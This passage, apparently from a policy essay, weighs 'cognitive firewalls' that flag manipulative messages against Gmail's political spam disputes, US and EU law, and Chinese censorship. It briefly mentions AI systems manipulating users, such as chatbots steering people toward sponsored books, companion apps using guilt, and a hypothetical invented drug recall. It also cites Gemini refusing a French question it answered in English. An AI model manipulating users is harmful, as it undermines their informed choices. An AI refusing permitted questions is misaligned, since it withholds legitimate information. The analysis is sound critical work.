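It is also unclear what result would be fair. The law professor Goldman (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* that every spam filter is biased, since that is the purpose of filtering. If one party sends more unwanted mail, a fair filter should block more of that party's mail. Equal treatment of similar messages is a better standard than equal blocking rates, but someone has to decide which messages are similar.

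Counting only spam can also miss milder forms of filtering. In a separate test, The Markup (2020) found that Gmail kept nearly 90 percent of political emails out of the primary inbox, across the political spectrum. It sent 50 percent to the "promotions" folder and 40 percent to spam.

### Lawsuits and political pressure over Gmail

Republican committees cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, describing its finding on whether the filters were biased as "a resounding 'yes.'" The commission dismissed the complaint. The Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September.

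A district judge dismissed the suit, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in January 2026. The appeals judges reasoned in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) that filtering is a service Google provides to its users, and that the RNC was not one of them. They added that a legal duty of care towards senders could deter useful spam filtering. TechFreedom, a think tank that supported Google, had argued that courts aren't equipped to second-guess a filter's constantly changing decisions.

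The ruling isn't binding precedent, and the court never examined whether Gmail was biased. Even so, it suggests that a sender blocked by a cognitive firewall would have little chance of winning in court.

#### The FTC's letter

In August 2025 Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to the head of Google's parent company. In the letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025), he argued that consumers expect to hear from the candidates they have chosen, so a partisan filter might be an unfair or deceptive practice. He warned of a possible investigation but didn't announce one, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted. Google denied any political bias.

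The letter relied on press reports that Gmail was flagging emails with links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, but not those from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. The security journalist Krebs (2025) offered another explanation. Companies that track spam maintain "spamtraps", unused addresses that shouldn't receive newsletters. In the last week of July 2025, WinRed emails reached one company's spamtraps nearly four times as often as ActBlue emails. Part of that difference could be due to differences in total mail volume, but emails to addresses that never signed up are good evidence of careless mailing lists.

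Techdirt's *FTC Chair Ferguson’s Ridiculous Crusade* called the letter an attempt to intimidate a private company over its editorial decisions. Another FTC case gives this worry some support. The agency demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. Judges observed that the demand didn't name a law the group might have broken, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, and the FTC withdrew it in April 2026.

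#### Later developments

A study by two economists, published in July 2026, gave Republicans a better argument. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports the study's estimate that Republicans missed out on 142,126 first-time donations in 2025 because of filtering. The estimated $117 million loss is more than $800 per missing donation, which seems high for online fundraising unless the total includes later gifts from the same people.

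The study found that first-time donations through WinRed fell by 75 percent across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo between late June and mid-September 2025. The fall ended when Google stopped using a popular blocklist that was wrongly flagging emails. Google's politics do not easily explain a fall that also occurred at two competitors. But the fall supports Buzzetti's complaint in *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* that a few mailbox providers have unaccountable power over political communication, even if their filtering is legitimate. A blocklist shared by many cognitive firewalls would create the same risk.

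In August 2026 Google announced that political campaigns could apply to bypass Gmail's usual spam filtering from 8 September, eight weeks before the midterm elections. It had run a similar pilot from September 2022 to January 2023. Campaigns must register with an election authority, pass identity checks and keep their spam rate below 0.3 percent over 14 days (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). Users can still block them, unsubscribe or report their emails, and campaigns that break the rules lose the exemption (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails*).

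The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) quotes a Democratic strategist who suspected that Google had given in to Republican pressure. Google said it wanted to connect people with emails they want. The politicians in this dispute wanted more of their own messages delivered, not fewer of their opponents'. Politicians could demand the same of a required cognitive firewall, and an exemption for campaigns would let through some of the most manipulative messages people receive.

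### What US law allows

American courts give people wide freedom to filter the messages they receive, and give governments much less freedom to filter those messages for them. Two old cases about paper mail show the difference.

In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let people order a company to stop sending them mail if they considered its advertisements sexually provocative. According to MTSU's *Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Department*, the Court reasoned that the law impeded the flow of ideas, but that the recipient's right to be left alone at home mattered more. The recipient, not an official, judged the material. A cognitive firewall that a person installs and controls has a similar justification.

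In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. People could still get their mail, but many would hesitate to put such a request on record. A state-required filter that adults had to ask to switch off would seem to raise a similar concern.

In *Lamont*, the Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, not those of its foreign senders. A ban on AI messages could therefore violate a reader's rights even if an AI system has none.

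#### Companies' filters and AI output

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that platforms make protected editorial choices when they apply their own content rules to a feed. A state generally can't override those choices to achieve a better political balance.

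This would probably protect a platform that built a cognitive firewall into its feed. Protection for filtering email and private chats is less certain, because the Court listed Gmail's filtering among the things it hadn't examined. Justice Barrett also asked whether a platform is still expressing a view if it lets an AI tool decide what is "hateful". The same question would arise if a company used a monitor model to decide what was "manipulative" and remove it.

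Courts haven't resolved whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never produced an appeals ruling.

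People who publish AI-made content have a stronger legal position. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-generated election content, in a case brought by the maker of a parody video.

A law could require warnings instead of blocking, but courts most readily accept required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. "An AI wrote this" may qualify, but "This message is manipulating you" is a judgement that the company could object to having to make.

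### Friction as a neutral rule

In 2023 Brett Frischmann, a law professor, and Susan Benesch, who studies speech that can lead to violence, argued that governments could avoid judging content by regulating friction, which is anything that slows people down online, such as a delay before posting or a limit on forwarding. They compare such regulation to the rules that stop demonstrators from using loudspeakers at night. US courts allow these "time, place and manner" rules if they are neutral about content, are narrowly tailored to a significant public interest and leave people other good ways to communicate.

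A limit on forwarding that applies to everyone is easier to defend than a limit aimed only at AI. A law that barred an AI system from starting conversations with more than 50 strangers a day, for example, would single out one kind of sender, even though it wouldn't mention any topic or opinion. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court accepted a distinction between speakers because it didn't reflect a preference for what they said.

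The legislature's reasons would therefore matter a great deal. If it wanted to limit volume because AI makes mass messaging cheap, the rule could well count as content-neutral. If it feared that AI was too persuasive, it would be regulating the effect of speech on listeners, which courts usually treat as regulating content.

The law would also need to fit the problem. A call centre with 500 employees could contact far more strangers than the AI, while a shopkeeper who used AI to translate 60 messages would break the limit. The government would have to explain why a cap on all bulk senders wouldn't work as well. Such a cap would also avoid having to prove that an AI wrote a message, which is difficult.

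Exceptions could undo the rule's neutrality. The federal ban on robocalls used to exempt calls to collect debts owed to the government. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that exemption because it favoured one subject, but kept the ban. An exemption for election messages would be vulnerable for the same reason. An exemption for messages to people who had agreed to be contacted would be safer, and would still let a pharmacy warn its patients about a recall.

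Frischmann and Benesch's argument is therefore most convincing for limits that apply to all high-volume senders. It offers much less support for delaying a chatbot's reply because a filter flagged it as manipulative, since that delay would depend entirely on the reply's content.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU regulates manipulation more directly. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems outright. A violation has to meet several conditions together:

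- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People consequently make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

An AI that invented a drug recall to make patients stop taking their tablets would probably meet all four. The chatbot that steered people towards sponsored books almost certainly wouldn't, because a book they might have enjoyed anyway does them no significant harm. Companion apps that use guilt to prolong a conversation are a borderline case. One extra conversation does little damage, but harm can accumulate over time, according to the Act's preamble.

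The word "effect" means a regulator doesn't have to prove the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. The regulator still has to show what people would otherwise have decided, which is difficult to do for a single user. An experiment comparing the system with an honest version could provide good evidence for a group of users.

In a paper on defences against foreign influence campaigns, van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act overlooks messages that hide the sender's intent. This criticism fits the first draft, which mentioned only subliminal techniques, better than the final text, which added manipulative and deceptive ones. But this article still does not prohibit hiding a goal unless doing so causes significant harm.

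Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a) by December 2026, so it is hard to know how strictly regulators will read these conditions.

The article's narrow wording helps guard against censorship. It doesn't require anyone to screen messages, and a company can challenge a penalty in court. The indirect effect could be broader, because a provider afraid of a large fine might voluntarily install an overcautious filter.

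### State filtering in China

China has the most developed state filtering. The system known abroad as the Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, and domestic platforms must remove forbidden posts themselves. Since 2023, chatbots open to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites subversion.

A 2024 technical standard turned these duties into a test. A chatbot should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones. The second threshold limits false positives, so a state can run a filter that is accurate by its own definitions and still a tool of censorship. Reducing errors further doesn't address the objection to who chooses those definitions.

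Those definitions needn't depend on whether a message is true. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that Chinese censors allowed a lot of criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead people to act together, even when the posts supported the government. A filter that predicted how messages change behaviour would be very useful for this kind of censorship.

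A state can also censor by applying friction selectively, as China does. Roberts describes how slow connections and extra steps keep most people away from sensitive material, although determined users can still find it. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and access alone did little to make students read sensitive news. Those who were also temporarily encouraged to visit foreign news sites kept reading them afterwards.

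China's government openly bans political opposition and its courts don't restrain it, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen in a democracy. The students' behaviour may not be limited to China, though. If people rarely look for what a filter has hidden, a right to switch the filter off protects fewer of them than it seems to.

### Cognitive liberty

Some people who care about free thought want more protection against manipulation. The legal scholar Nita Farahany defends a right to "cognitive liberty", meaning self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. Human rights law treats freedom of thought as absolute, unlike freedom of expression, which governments may restrict on certain grounds. In a 2021 report, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, Ahmed Shaheed, suggested that freedom of thought includes the right not to have one's thoughts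 impermissibly altered.

On this view, a government that does nothing isn't neutral, because it leaves people exposed to companies that study their weaknesses and profit from them. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that a filter's harms are direct and easy to see, as when a platform deletes someone's post, while the harms of manipulation are spread across a society. They think inaction could be less ethical than countermeasures with carefully managed risks.

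Civil-liberties critics reply that a state with a duty to protect minds must decide which influences corrupt them. Religious conversion, advertising and angry political speeches can all change people in ways they later regret. A filter also has to read private conversations, which threatens the right to keep one's thoughts to oneself, another part of the same freedom.

Van Diggelen and colleagues share some of these concerns. They rate detecting and removing hostile messages as high risk, because false positives could mainly affect vulnerable groups, but they rate gatekeeping by regulators as only medium risk. These ratings are initial opinions based partly on workshops with ten experts. The medium rating seems too low, since an official gatekeeper would also influence which of its own mistakes get corrected.

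The two sides disagree least about a filter the user controls. It protects people's ability to think for themselves without giving anyone authority over what others may hear. They disagree mainly about people who wouldn't choose a filter, including many of those most at risk. A stronger default is easier to justify for children, and for narrow situations such as a payment during a suspicious call, than for adults' political conversations.

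### Judging the safeguards

User choice is the best protection against censorship, provided the choice has an effect. Outlook and Yahoo let users move emails out of spam but then largely ignored those corrections. A cognitive firewall should let people turn off a category of warnings, such as those about political messages, and apply the change immediately. Middleware would go further by letting them replace the company that writes the rules. The drawback is that someone could choose a filter that labels every opposing argument manipulative.

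A filter could also list what it has blocked and why, like a spam folder. This would make secret censorship difficult, and the user could send examples to a journalist or researcher. But Iqbal and colleagues note that people rarely open their spam folders, and few undecided voters would do so to correct a filter's bias. Warnings that leave messages visible are therefore better than a list of hidden messages.

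Appeals are most useful to senders, who have the strongest reason to complain but often don't know that a filter has blocked them. A fair system would notify identifiable senders, give a specific reason and have someone other than the filter's operator hear disputes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals and handle complaints, although it wasn't written for private filters. Spammers could abuse an appeals system by using AI to file thousands of appeals and learning from each answer how to evade the filter. Appeals are also slow, so a political campaign might win one only after the election, when it would be of little use.

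Outside audits can find patterns that no single user or sender would notice. Iqbal and colleagues needed only 102 accounts and no help from the email companies. They couldn't run their ideal test, in which both parties' candidates send identical emails, because they had no control over what the campaigns wrote. An auditor of a cognitive firewall could easily run such a test by writing the messages. The same appeal to fear could name a Republican in one version and a Democrat in the other. If the filter flagged 5 percent of one set and 8 percent of the other, about 1,050 messages per party would normally be enough to detect the difference.

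Such tests should also cover different languages. *Whose Safety?* (Isackson, 2026) describes Gemini refusing a question in French about unrest in Paris but answering a similar one in English. This is a single anecdote, and Gemini's claim that its safety filters caused the refusal may be wrong, but an auditor could check for the problem by submitting the same questions in both languages.

Auditors who can only test a filter from outside can't tell why it treats two messages differently. To find out, they would need to see the operator's rules and a sample of its decisions, with private details removed. They would also need to be independent of the company and the government. If the agency that defined manipulation also chose the auditor, the auditor might confirm that the filter applied the definition evenly without asking whether the definition was fair.
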